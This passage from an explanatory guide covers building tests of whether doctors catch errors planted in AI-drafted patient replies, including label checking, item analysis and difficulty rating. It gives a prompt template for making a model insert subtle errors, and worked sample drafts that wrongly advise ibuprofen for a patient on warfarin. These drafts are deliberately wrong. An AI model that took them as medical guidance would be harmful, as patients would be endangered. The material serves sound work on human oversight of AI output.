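Synthetic errors can include nearly all of a model's real errors when the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program designed to imitate a model's multiplication mistakes. For each of 100 real mistakes, the researchers sampled 10,000 artificial ones, and nearly all the real mistakes appeared among them. A reply to a patient can go wrong in far more ways than a step in a multiplication, so the clinic can't expect the same coverage.

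### Choosing between the methods

The four methods have different strengths:

| Method | Cost | Control over the type of error | Closeness to the deployed system's own mistakes | Consistency of the surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a wrong answer | Very low | Low, unless the prompt names the error | Doubtful, especially in wording | Usually good, because the model writes the whole answer |
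| Edit a correct draft | Low, but someone must check each edit | High | Good in style, uncertain for the error itself | Poor unless the prompt asks for related changes |
| Train on real errors | High | Moderate | Potentially good, given thousands of labelled errors | Untested for replies to patients |
| Collect a handicapped model's mistakes | Depends on how many drafts are wrong | Low | Best, if the clinic uses its own system | Best |

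Generating text costs very little, so nearly all the money goes to checking it. In the earlier made-up budget, expert writers needed 60 hours, which cost £6,000. If a model edits the 80 drafts instead and a doctor still spends 15 minutes checking each one, the clinic pays for 20 hours, or £2,000.

The cost of collecting a handicapped model's mistakes depends on how often it makes them. If one draft in five is wrong, a doctor would need to read 200 drafts to find 40 errors. At three minutes a draft, plus 15 minutes to check each error, this also takes 20 hours. If only one draft in 100 is wrong, the doctor has to read 4,000, and the cost rises to £21,000 unless a keyword search can narrow them down. Sonwane and colleagues warn that their method may stop working as models improve, because a strong enough model will add the feature without breaking anything.

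The clinic could therefore start by withholding information from its own system, which should give realistic examples of common errors. It could then edit correct drafts to get the rare, dangerous errors in its specifications. Asking a model for a wrong answer is good enough for a quick trial of the test. Training a generator makes sense only for an organisation with thousands of labelled errors.

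### A prompt for the warfarin case

Suppose the clinic wants to edit the ibuprofen error into this sound draft:

> I'm sorry to hear your knee is sore. You can take paracetamol, 1 g up to four times a day, with at least four hours between doses. Please avoid ibuprofen, which can cause bleeding in people who take warfarin. If paracetamol hasn't helped after a week, let us know and we'll arrange an examination.

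It could use the following template, filling in the square brackets from the error specification:

```
You are helping a clinic test whether its doctors check AI-drafted
replies. A doctor will see your edited draft during the test. The
clinic will not send it to a patient.

Patient's message: [message]
Medication list: [list]
Sound draft: [draft]
Error to insert: [type, severity, location and wrong advice]
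Evidence that exposes the error: [evidence]

1. Insert this error and no other.
2. Change everything in the draft that depends on it, such as doses,
   warnings and later mentions of the same drug.
3. Leave the rest of the wording and the layout as they are.
4. Stay within 10% of the original length, and sound no more certain
   than the original.
5. Do not hint that the advice is wrong, and do not mention the
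   evidence that exposes it.
6. If you cannot make the error plausible, say so and return no draft.

Return the edited draft, then list every change with its old and new
wording.
```

The opening gives the model an honest reason for the request, which may prevent a refusal. The clinic has to make sure the promise about patients is true. A simple program can use the list of changes to confirm that the model made the edits it reported and no others.

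Even with these rules, the first attempt might be poor. This one is invented, but it has typical faults:

> I'm sorry to hear your knee is sore. You should definitely take ibuprofen, 400 mg up to four times a day, with at least four hours between doses. It is completely safe with warfarin. If paracetamol hasn't helped after a week, let us know and we'll arrange an examination.

The words "definitely" and "completely safe" are much more confident than anything in the original. Mentioning warfarin reminds the doctor of the interaction they are supposed to notice themselves. The last sentence still refers to paracetamol, which the draft no longer recommends. The model also kept "four times a day" from the original, which adds up to 1,600 mg of ibuprofen a day, above the usual non-prescription limit of 1,200 mg.

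The clinic should send the draft back with these faults listed one by one, since "make it more realistic" would leave the model to guess. It could ask for the original's "you can take", a standard dose of ibuprofen, no mention of warfarin, and a corrected last sentence. It could also ask for some harmless advice to replace the missing warning, so that the reply doesn't become noticeably shorter. The result might be:

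> I'm sorry to hear your knee is sore. You can take ibuprofen, 400 mg up to three times a day, with at least six hours between doses. Take it with food, and rest the knee when you can over the next few days. If ibuprofen hasn't helped after a week, let us know and we'll arrange an examination.

Now the draft is wrong only because this patient takes warfarin, and the doctor has to check the medication list or remember the patient to know that.

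A second model could criticise the errors. In Keramati and colleagues' test with their Java programs, one copy of a model criticised the errors and another rewrote them, for up to four rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4, this brought the programs closest to real students' code but also made them more alike, as the average difference between them fell from about 63 edits to 47. The clinic should therefore limit the number of rounds and read the finished drafts side by side to check whether the revisions have given them all the same harmless sentence about rest.

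## Confirming that each planted error is really wrong

If a hospital prescribed the patient's warfarin and it never reached the clinic's medication list, a doctor who approves the finished ibuprofen draft has not been careless, but the test will still record a miss. An item's label is the tester's record of whether it is wrong or correct, and it can fail in four ways:

| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
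|---|---|---|
| The edited draft is still correct | "1 g of paracetamol" becomes "two 500 mg tablets" | Approving it counts as a miss |
| The edited draft is defensible | "Let us know after a week" becomes "after ten days" | A reasonable judgement counts as a miss |
| The doctor can't see that the draft is wrong | The warfarin is not on the medication list | Even the most careful doctor gets a miss |
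| The "correct" draft has an error of its own | The draft leaves out a blood test the patient needs | Adding the test counts as a false alarm |

The sound draft behind the ibuprofen example may itself have the last problem. It recommends up to 4 g of paracetamol a day and a follow-up after a week. Several days at that dose can strengthen warfarin's effect, so some doctors would add a blood test.

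### How bad labels change the score

Suppose a careful doctor catches 90% of real errors and rejects 5% of sound drafts (made-up figures). The clinic tries to plant errors in 100 drafts, but ten of the drafts are still sound. On average the doctor rejects 81 of the 90 drafts with real errors and 0.5 of the ten sound ones, so the apparent catch rate is 81.5%, and even a perfect doctor would score only 90%.

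If b is the share of planted errors that are really sound, h the true catch rate and f the true false-alarm rate, then:

apparent catch rate = (1 − b)h + bf

The score therefore falls by b(h − f), and it falls most for the doctors who are best at telling wrong drafts from sound ones. The suspicious colleague from the first section, who catches 95% of errors but rejects 60% of sound drafts, loses 3.5 points and scores 91.5%. The colleague's lead over the careful doctor grows from 5 points to 10.

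Errors in the supposedly correct drafts distort the results in a similar way. If 10% of those drafts are wrong, the careful doctor's apparent false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 13.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%).

| Careful doctor | All labels right | 10% of labels wrong in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 81.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 13.5% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.93 | 2.00 |

### Edits that leave the output correct

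Software engineers have studied this problem for decades in mutation testing, where they make small changes to a program and see whether its tests fail. Some altered programs, called "equivalent mutants", behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers might check whether a > b. Changing this to a ≥ b makes no difference, because when the numbers are equal the function returns the same value either way. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

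Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%, while *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) calls them typically negligible in practice. The estimates may differ partly because researchers count different sets of mutants. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) estimates that 5.75% of 18,223 mutants written by students were equivalent. Among the 1,628 mutants that the students' tests had not caught, the share was about 64%.

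*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) also examined 381 model-written mutants that had passed the existing tests, and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent to the original code. In most of these, the model had only added a comment, such as one marking a bug that wasn't there.

Newer models can do better when the task is well defined. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, showed models a program and its basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass them. They then ran a much larger set of tests to confirm the bug. The most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 542 mutants, and the larger set confirmed 443 as faulty. Another 65 passed every test, so one of the researchers examined them by hand:

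- 49 were real bugs that the larger set had missed.
- 9 were equivalent, including 3 that went wrong only on inputs the task had ruled out.
- 7 were ambiguous because the task was unclear. One task asked for a program to merge three lists of labelled entries, without saying which entry to keep if two had the same label.

Equivalent mutants were therefore less than 2% of the mutants the model wrote, but 14% of those the tests didn't catch. The clinic should likewise expect that if it keeps the errors doctors miss most often, it will also keep most of the drafts with nothing wrong in them.

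Filtering out easy errors can turn a small share of bad labels into a large one. For *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, GPT-5 wrote 9,105 errors that passed a filter for invalid ones. Further filters removed easy errors, leaving 632. If 1% of the 9,105 had been invalid and all of those had survived, they would have made up 14% of the final set.

Similar doubts apply to errors that nobody catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers, which together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions. One removed a paper's statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported every measure. A paper without these statements isn't necessarily wrong, though Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about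 unreported measures. Litvak also checked only some of the errors by hand, so the seven may include both errors that are very hard to catch and deletions wrongly labeled as errors.

### The FormalRx pipeline

*FormalRx* shows how a large project can check its labels, and how much uncertainty remains. The researchers started with 17,825 correct translations of mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and Claude Sonnet 4 added errors from a list of 28 types. In one case, it changed a statement about the product of two functions into one about their sum.

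| Step | Faulty translations left |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 adds the errors | 70,832 |
| The Lean compiler rejects those it can't process | 56,673 |
| A second pass checks the type of each error | 52,521 |

The compiler, like the validator that Zubeldia and colleagues used, checks only form, so it accepts both correct and faulty translations. It also rejected some altered statements only because they used outdated notation.

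The second pass was not fully independent, because the checker was Claude Sonnet 4 again. It was given the original translation, the altered one and the proposed label, and was told that most labels were reliable. It was also asked which type of error the change had introduced, which presupposes that there was one. This method is reasonable for correcting labels but weak at finding edits that did no harm.

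Human experts then judged 240 outputs from each step. They approved 188 of the inserted errors (78%) and 207 of the second pass's results (86%). In a separate check of 200 examples, 196 had the right label (98%). The 86% may be lower than the 98% because the experts also considered each error's location, explanation and correction.

A true statement could also count as wrong here. One alteration changed "if and only if" to "implies", which left a true but weaker statement. That is an error in a translation, which has to match the original exactly, but a sentence in a reply to a patient may be acceptable even if it says slightly less than the original.

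### What a second model can confirm

A second model can answer narrow questions, such as whether a draft still contains a warning against ibuprofen or whether warfarin appears on the medication list. It is less reliable at recognizing harmless edits. Meta's model-based checker found only 65 of the 137 equivalent mutants, even with "unsure" counted as a detection. A simple program that removed added comments and exact copies of the original raised the share found to 96%. The clinic should likewise use ordinary software for any check that can be done mechanically.

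Using a different model may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so the clinic can't treat a draft as correct just because two models found nothing wrong.

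People should therefore check the models' work. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026), one model wrote mutants and another checked them without seeing the first model's reasoning. People settled unclear cases and reviewed a random 20% of the accepted mutants. If they disagreed with the checker on more than 10% of the sample, they reviewed the whole batch.

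Checking a 20% sample works for thousands of items but not for the clinic's 40. If four of the 40 labels are bad, a random check of eight will miss all four 39% of the time, so the clinic should have people check every planted error.

### Checking the correct items too

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradicted the text. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. All the papers had passed peer review, so a tester might easily have used them as "correct" items.

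The researchers measured the checker's precision, the share of flagged mistakes that were real, by examining all 316 flags in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 (83%). Some of the false flags came from unusual notation, and another arose when the software that read the papers dropped a square root sign.

The team needed known mistakes to measure recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker found. They took five papers that team members had co-written and made three copies of each, with six inserted mistakes per copy. The checker found an average of 60% of the 90 mistakes over three runs.

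Together, the two measurements give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes:

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.4 per paper

Most of the mistakes were minor, and the estimate assumes that inserted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones. The precision figure may not apply to every paper, because the researchers sampled only papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious. They also knew what the checker had flagged when they judged each case, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

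The clinic's drafts are much shorter than research papers, but the clinic still can't assume that a draft is correct just because a doctor sent it. Chen and colleagues' automated checker found errors even in drafts that clinicians had used. One check won't remove every error either. If 20 of 200 supposedly correct drafts are wrong and a check finds 60% of them, removing those 12 leaves eight wrong drafts among 188, or about 4%.

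### A protocol for the clinic

The clinic needs at least two doctors to check the labels, because one person's judgement can be badly wrong. In the game that Straubinger and colleagues studied, students could concede that a mutant they had written was equivalent. They did so 1,000 times and were wrong 658 times, although some may have conceded just to get on with the game.

The two doctors should not have written any of the errors and should not be reviewers in the test. They could work as follows:

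1. **Read the drafts blind.** Each doctor separately reads the planted errors and the supposedly correct drafts in random order, without knowing how many are wrong. They see exactly what a reviewer would see, but have no time limit. They note anything they would correct and the evidence for it.
2. **Compare passages.** For each planted error, they see the original and altered passages side by side, without labels, and say whether one, both or neither is acceptable. Some pairs from the correct drafts should differ only in harmless wording, so that seeing a pair doesn't reveal an error.
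3. **Give a verdict.** Each doctor decides whether each draft is sound or wrong, and points to the evidence on the screen.

Comparing the original and edited passages distinguishes errors that are hard to spot from passages wrongly labeled as errors. If a doctor misses the ibuprofen advice at first but rejects it immediately in the comparison, the error is real and the clinic can keep it. If the doctor accepts both passages, the edit may not have introduced an error. If the doctor accepts neither, the original probably also contains an error.

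The clinic can then measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the doctors judge 80 drafts, each calls 40 of them wrong, and they agree on 72, or 90%. Two people who each called half the drafts wrong at random would agree 50% of the time, so κ is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. The experts in *FormalRx* reached 0.68 when judging inserted errors. If κ is low, many drafts may be ambiguous or the instructions may be unclear. Even if κ is high, the doctors may share an outdated belief, so the clinic should also check the evidence against a current guideline.

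The clinic should drop the eight disputed drafts from the scored test, along with any draft whose label contradicts the verdict both doctors agreed on. If a draft labeled correct turns out to contain an error, the clinic can fix it, but both doctors should then check it again. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used a similar safeguard in a test of human reviewers. It added errors only to AI reasoning that had been correct, and verified by hand that each of the 42 altered examples contained exactly one intended error.

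The earlier budget allowed one doctor 15 minutes for each of 80 planted drafts, so having a second doctor check them would add 20 hours, or £2,000, excluding any time either doctor spends reading correct drafts. Dropping disputed items also makes the test less like ordinary work, where doctors often disagree about whether a draft needs changing. The clinic should report how many drafts it dropped and apply the catch rate only to errors that doctors agree are errors.

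## Checking that the errors are neither too obvious nor impossible to catch

A planted error that every doctor catches, or that none catches, doesn't help distinguish careful doctors from careless ones, even if it is indisputably an error. Suppose a test has ten errors, and every doctor catches the same six and misses the same two. Every doctor will score between 60% and 80%, and any difference between their scores will come from the other two errors.

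The difficulty of the errors can also affect the results more than anything the reviewers do. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes a large trial in which 1.8% of staff fell for a fake email about an Outlook password and 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7% on average. A company that used the vacation email one year and the password email the next would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Rozema and Davis (2025) warn in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* that organisations with a target such as a 2% click rate may reach it just by sending emails that are easy to spot.

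The same applies to AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They also rejected 10% of the correct ratings. With that false-alarm rate, their sensitivity (d') is 0.73 on the smallest errors and 1.41 on the largest, so the same experts look about twice as good when tested on the largest errors as on the smallest.

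### Difficulty and discrimination

Exam writers have standard methods for finding questions that are too easy, too hard or faulty, and the clinic can use the same methods on planted errors. To do this, it needs a pilot in which doctors who won't take part in the real test review the drafts under normal conditions.

Item difficulty is the share of pilot reviewers who catch an error, so a higher number means an easier error. Item discrimination measures how closely catching one error is associated with catching the others. A simple way to calculate it, which Real Statistics demonstrates, is to rank reviewers by overall score and subtract the bottom third's catch rate for an error from the top third's.

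Say 12 doctors each review 20 planted errors, mixed with sound drafts. For each error, the clinic ranks the doctors by how many of the other 19 they caught. Here are five of the errors, with made-up results:

| Error | Top 4 | Middle 4 | Bottom 4 | Difficulty | Discrimination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin | 4 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 0.75 | Keep |
| Rest for a warfarin patient's swollen knee | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.50 | Keep |
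| Prescription renewal instructions for a sore knee | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 | Revise or drop |
| Wrong dose of a rare drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | Investigate |
| Emergency department for an ordinary cold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% | −0.50 | Investigate |

The last error's difficulty is reasonable, but the doctors who did best overall were the least likely to catch it. They may have noticed the unnecessary referral and left it in as a precaution. University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* says a negative discrimination value like this one may mean that the answer key is wrong, so people who know the subject choose a correct answer that gets no credit.

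The top-minus-bottom method ignores the middle third. A correlation between catching the error and the number of other errors caught uses all 12 doctors:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average number of other errors caught by the doctors who caught this one, and M₀ is the average for those who missed it. s is the standard deviation of the number of other errors caught across all the doctors, and p is the item difficulty. For the ibuprofen error, suppose the eight doctors who caught it found 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 and 7 of the other errors, and the four who missed it found 8, 6, 5 and 4. Then M₁ is 11.4, M₀ is 5.75, s is 3.45 and p is 0.67, which gives an r of 0.77. The University of Washington classes an r above 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor.

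For the pilot with 12 doctors, a workable rule would be:

- **Keep** an error that 3 to 10 doctors catch, if discrimination is positive.
- **Revise** an error that 11 or 12 doctors catch, or drop it if nobody can make it subtler.
- **Investigate** an error that 0 to 2 doctors catch, or one with zero or negative discrimination. Show the pilot doctors the answer and ask whether they could have known it from what was on the screen. Keep the error if they could, and otherwise revise or drop it.

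Biro and colleagues' four errors had catch rates of 25% to 35%, so they would meet the difficulty requirement. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) describes them as objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

The clinic can make exceptions for easy errors. Guidance from the University of Illinois lets teachers keep an exam question that everyone answers correctly if they want to check that students know the basics and the exam has enough other questions to distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. Similarly, one or two absurd drafts could show whether a doctor is opening the drafts at all.

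Exam guides recommend a difficulty slightly above the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score, though their exact figures differ. For true-or-false questions, the University of Texas' *Interpreting Test Results* recommends 75% and the University of Washington recommends 85%. In the clinic, a doctor gets credit only for fixing the specific error or giving it as the reason for rejection, so guessing almost never works and the midpoint is about 50%.

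But if the clinic keeps only errors that about half the pilot doctors catch, its reviewers will probably catch about half of them too. The test can still compare doctors with each other or track them over time, but the clinic has effectively chosen the average score in advance. To estimate what share of natural errors its doctors catch, it has to keep easy and hard errors in their natural proportions and drop only those with faulty labels.

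Discrimination also depends on the test measuring one skill. A doctor who is good at spotting drug interactions may be average at noticing omissions, so an omission could have a low correlation in a test made up mostly of drug errors. The clinic shouldn't drop the omission for that reason alone.

With only 12 doctors, these numbers are rough. If 8 of 12 catch an error, the true share could plausibly be from 39% to 86%. Even if all 12 catch it, as many as a quarter of all doctors might miss it. An observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the clinic can use the rule to pick out errors that need another look, but not to rank the rest. BYU's *ITEM STATISTICS AND ANALYSIS* recommends combining results when a test is reused, and the clinic could add the real reviewers' results to the pilot's as they come in.

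The pilot doctors should also resemble the reviewers. The University of Minnesota's *ITEM ANALYSIS REPORT* notes that difficulty depends heavily on who takes the test. An error that half the cardiologists in a pilot catch might be nearly impossible for a junior doctor in general practice to catch.

### What reviewers would do without AI

A pilot shows how many doctors miss an error, but the clinic also needs to know how doctors answer each case without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that agreeing with the AI isn't evidence that a person relied on it if their own first answer was the same.

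Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested radiologists on 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, each time deciding whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI program, but one of the researchers had chosen them all. Of the 90 results, 78 were correct, 4 were "normal" for a patient with cancer, and 8 were "abnormal" for a healthy patient.

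The three sessions with AI differed in how the researchers presented the results. In two of them, they told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay on file, and in one of these two a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. In the remaining session, they said they would delete the result. The table shows how often readers were wrong on the 12 X-rays with false results:

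| | No AI | AI result kept | AI result deleted | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI falsely said "normal": reader missed the cancer | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| AI falsely said "abnormal": reader ordered an unnecessary scan | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The four missed cancers are good test items because readers nearly always got them right alone. When readers got them wrong with AI, the AI was probably the reason. At the 33.0% rate, only about one miss in 12 would have happened without it.

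The eight false alarms are harder to interpret. The 86% error rate overstates how much readers deferred to the AI. They were wrong more than half the time without it, so about 60% of those errors would have happened anyway. The researchers had told the readers that the patients were all smokers aged 55 to 75, which may have made them quick to order a scan. The error rate on these items reflects how cautious the readers were and how suspicious the X-rays looked, as well as how much the readers relied on the AI.

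This doesn't mean that the readers relied on the AI less in these cases. Readers were right 48.6% of the time alone and 14.0% of the time with the false alarm, so the AI overturned at least 71% of the judgements they would otherwise have got right. For the missed cancers, the same calculation gives 31%. People may be easier to sway when they are already unsure. The clinic can make the same calculation for any error:

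share overturned = (right without AI − right with wrong AI) / right without AI

This estimate assumes that a wrong draft never leads someone to the right answer. If a wrong draft prompts some doctors to check and they do better as a result, the true share is higher.

The figures from Bernstein and colleagues are very uncertain, because the analysis included only five radiologists. The researchers excluded a sixth, who suspected that the study was about the readers' own behaviour. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.4% to 16.0% for the 2.7% figure and 19.4% to 82.3% for the 51.4% figure. The session without AI always came first, so some of the difference could reflect changes over time.

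An older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, used separate groups of readers. When a computer program failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using the program recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of those reading without it. The missing marks made readers much less likely to recognise these cancers, but more than half of the unaided readers missed them too.

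The clinic can get a baseline in the same pilot by randomly choosing, for each error, which doctors get the draft and which write their own reply. No doctor should do both for the same error, because they would remember the case. If 95% of unaided doctors avoid ibuprofen but only 67% of those given a draft that includes it take it out, the error is a good test of reliance on the draft. If only 30% of unaided doctors arrange an examination for the swollen knee, and 25% of those with the draft do, the clinic has mainly found a gap in its doctors' knowledge.

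### Using AI reviewers as a first filter

Pilots are expensive. If 12 doctors each review 40 planted errors and 40 sound drafts at three minutes a draft, the clinic pays for 48 hours, or £4,800 at the earlier rate of £100 an hour. Removing the most obvious errors first would save money, and an AI reviewer can do some of that cheaply. OpenAI's one-miss-in-three rule for its bug-writers was a filter of this kind.

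A first set of errors may need a lot of filtering. In Litvak, the first errors planted in the psychology papers were so basic that the AI reviewers caught them all immediately. Making harder ones took several rounds of revision and partly involved deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs and the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure. On the revised set of 100 errors, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. The only errors that every system missed were the seven omissions.

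Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors, while pooling different models raised the total from 71 to 91. If the clinic wants a stricter filter, it should therefore add a different model before adding more runs of the same one. This would cost little, since GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and a reply to a patient is far shorter.

A model that raises enough objections will eventually find the planted error by luck. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were right. The clinic could allow the model one objection per draft and also run it on the draft without the planted error. If the model makes the same objection to both versions, it hasn't found the planted error.

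The share of errors caught also depends on the model. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, the three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two open-weight models built for reviewing papers caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

The main problem is that errors that are easy for a model to catch may be hard for a person. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how difficult 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam were for 21 language models and for medical students, more than 300 of whom had tried each question. The correlation between the two was only 0.13. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

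Asking a model to predict what people will find hard didn't work much better. GPT-5, the best of the models on the medical questions, made predictions that had a 0.36 correlation with the students' results. Telling a model to act like a weak student also made little difference to its answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. Models agreed more with one another than with people, so averaging several models won't necessarily help. Newer models can answer even more of the hard questions, which probably makes their success a worse guide to what people find hard.

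The mismatch was mostly in questions that students found hard and models found easy. Among the third of the medical questions that students found easiest, there was no question that most of the models got wrong. So when a model misses an error, that is some evidence that the error isn't trivial for people, but when a model finds one, that is little evidence that people will find it easily. However, answering an exam question is a different task from checking a draft. Omissions could also be an exception, since models seem to find them especially hard to spot.

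If the clinic threw out every error that a strong model caught, it would lose many that doctors miss. It would do better to run the model twice, first with the draft alone and then with the patient's message and medication list as well:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the error from the draft alone | The draft contradicts itself, or the advice is absurd for anyone | Revise it before the pilot |
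| The model finds the error only with the message and medication list | A reader has to check the evidence | Send it to the pilot |
| The model misses the error both times | The error is subtle, is an omission, or isn't really an error | Check the label again, then send it to the pilot |

The first ibuprofen draft, which still mentioned paracetamol at the end, would probably fail at the first step. The finished version should reach the second, because ibuprofen is ordinary advice for a sore knee until someone notices that the patient takes warfarin. The filter removes errors that the draft itself reveals, and the pilot then shows which of the remaining errors are hard for doctors to catch.

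### Rating difficulty in advance

Companies that send simulated phishing emails also have to get the difficulty right. Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. NIST developed the Phish Scale to help explain such differences. It rates how hard it is for people to recognise an email as phishing. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to use it.

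The first part of the rating is a count of cues, which are visible features that could reveal that the email is fake. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a disguised link, a generic greeting and an offer that is too good to be true. The rater counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes count as five cues.

The second part, premise alignment, is how well the email fits the recipient's work. The rater scores five elements from 0 to 8 in steps of two, adds the first four and subtracts the fifth, which covers any training or warnings the recipient has had. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or more is strong. The two parts together give the difficulty:

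| | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company, each of whom received one simulated phishing email. Click rates were 7.0% for emails rated easy, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. But the ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, partly because few employees clicked at any difficulty level.

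The study supports NIST's formula less than it first appears to, because some of its ratings don't follow the formula. One email with 18 cues and a poor fit with employees' work was rated hard, although it would be least difficult according to the table above. Every email listed had at least 13 cues. The results suggest that security staff can roughly predict which emails will fool people, but don't show that counting cues is what enables them to do so.

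It is also unclear which cues matter. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and its preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. Rozema and Davis add that AI-written phishing emails lack many traditional flaws, so the scale may work less well on them. AI-drafted replies are just as fluent, and most of the cues to a planted error will be in the patient's record or the medical content.

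The clinic could adapt the scale by counting anything on the screen that should make a doctor suspicious. The finished ibuprofen draft has one cue, the warfarin on the medication list. The first attempt has six: the warfarin on the list, "definitely", "completely safe", the mention of warfarin in the reply, the excessive dose and the leftover paracetamol. NIST's bands are too wide for a short reply, so the clinic might label one cue "few", two to four "some", and five or more "many".

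The five elements of fit could become:

| Phish Scale element | Version for the clinic | Score for the ibuprofen draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mimics a workplace process | Looks like drafts the doctor approves every day | 8 |
| Is relevant to the recipient's work | Gives advice that suits most patients with this complaint | 8 |
| Matches current events | Fits a recent pattern, such as a run of similar messages | 2 |
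| Raises concern about not clicking | Makes a delay seem harmful, for example because the patient is in pain | 4 |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | The doctor has had training or reminders about this danger | 6 |

The total is 8 + 8 + 2 + 4 − 6 = 16, a medium fit. The finished draft counts as very difficult because it has only one cue, while the first attempt has six and counts as moderately difficult.

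These scores are guesses until the clinic compares them with its pilot results. In the made-up results, 8 of 12 doctors caught the error in the finished draft, so the rating of "very difficult" was too high, perhaps because doctors know the dangers of warfarin so well. Two people should rate each error separately before the pilot, so that the results can't influence them. If doctors miss the errors rated as harder more often, the clinic can use the scale to choose replacement errors without running a full pilot every time.

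The clinic can also use the scale to decide how to adjust an error that is too hard or too easy to catch. To make the ibuprofen draft easier, it could have the patient mention warfarin in the message. To make it harder, it could place warfarin ninth on a list of twelve medicines. It shouldn't make the error easier by adding strange wording to the draft, because that would be a tell.

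## Checking that planted errors look like real ones

Even if a planted error is definitely wrong and suitably difficult to spot, it fails if the doctor realises it is a test. This is a different problem from the error being too obvious. A reply that tells a patient with a sore knee how to renew a prescription is obviously wrong, but it may not look planted. The finished ibuprofen draft is subtle, but if it comes with a message from a patient nobody at the clinic has ever seen, the doctor may guess that it is a test before reading the medical advice.

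Tells inflate the catch rate. In a made-up example, a doctor recognises a third of the planted errors as tests and catches 60% of the rest by reading them, so the clinic records a catch rate of about 73%. Over several months, the test may also make the doctor's checking worse, because the doctor may learn to look for the tell instead of checking the advice.

### Threat image projection at airports

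Airports have faced this problem for years. They use threat image projection, which superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who notices something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the object was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also records each screener's hit rate. At many European airports, a screener whose rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

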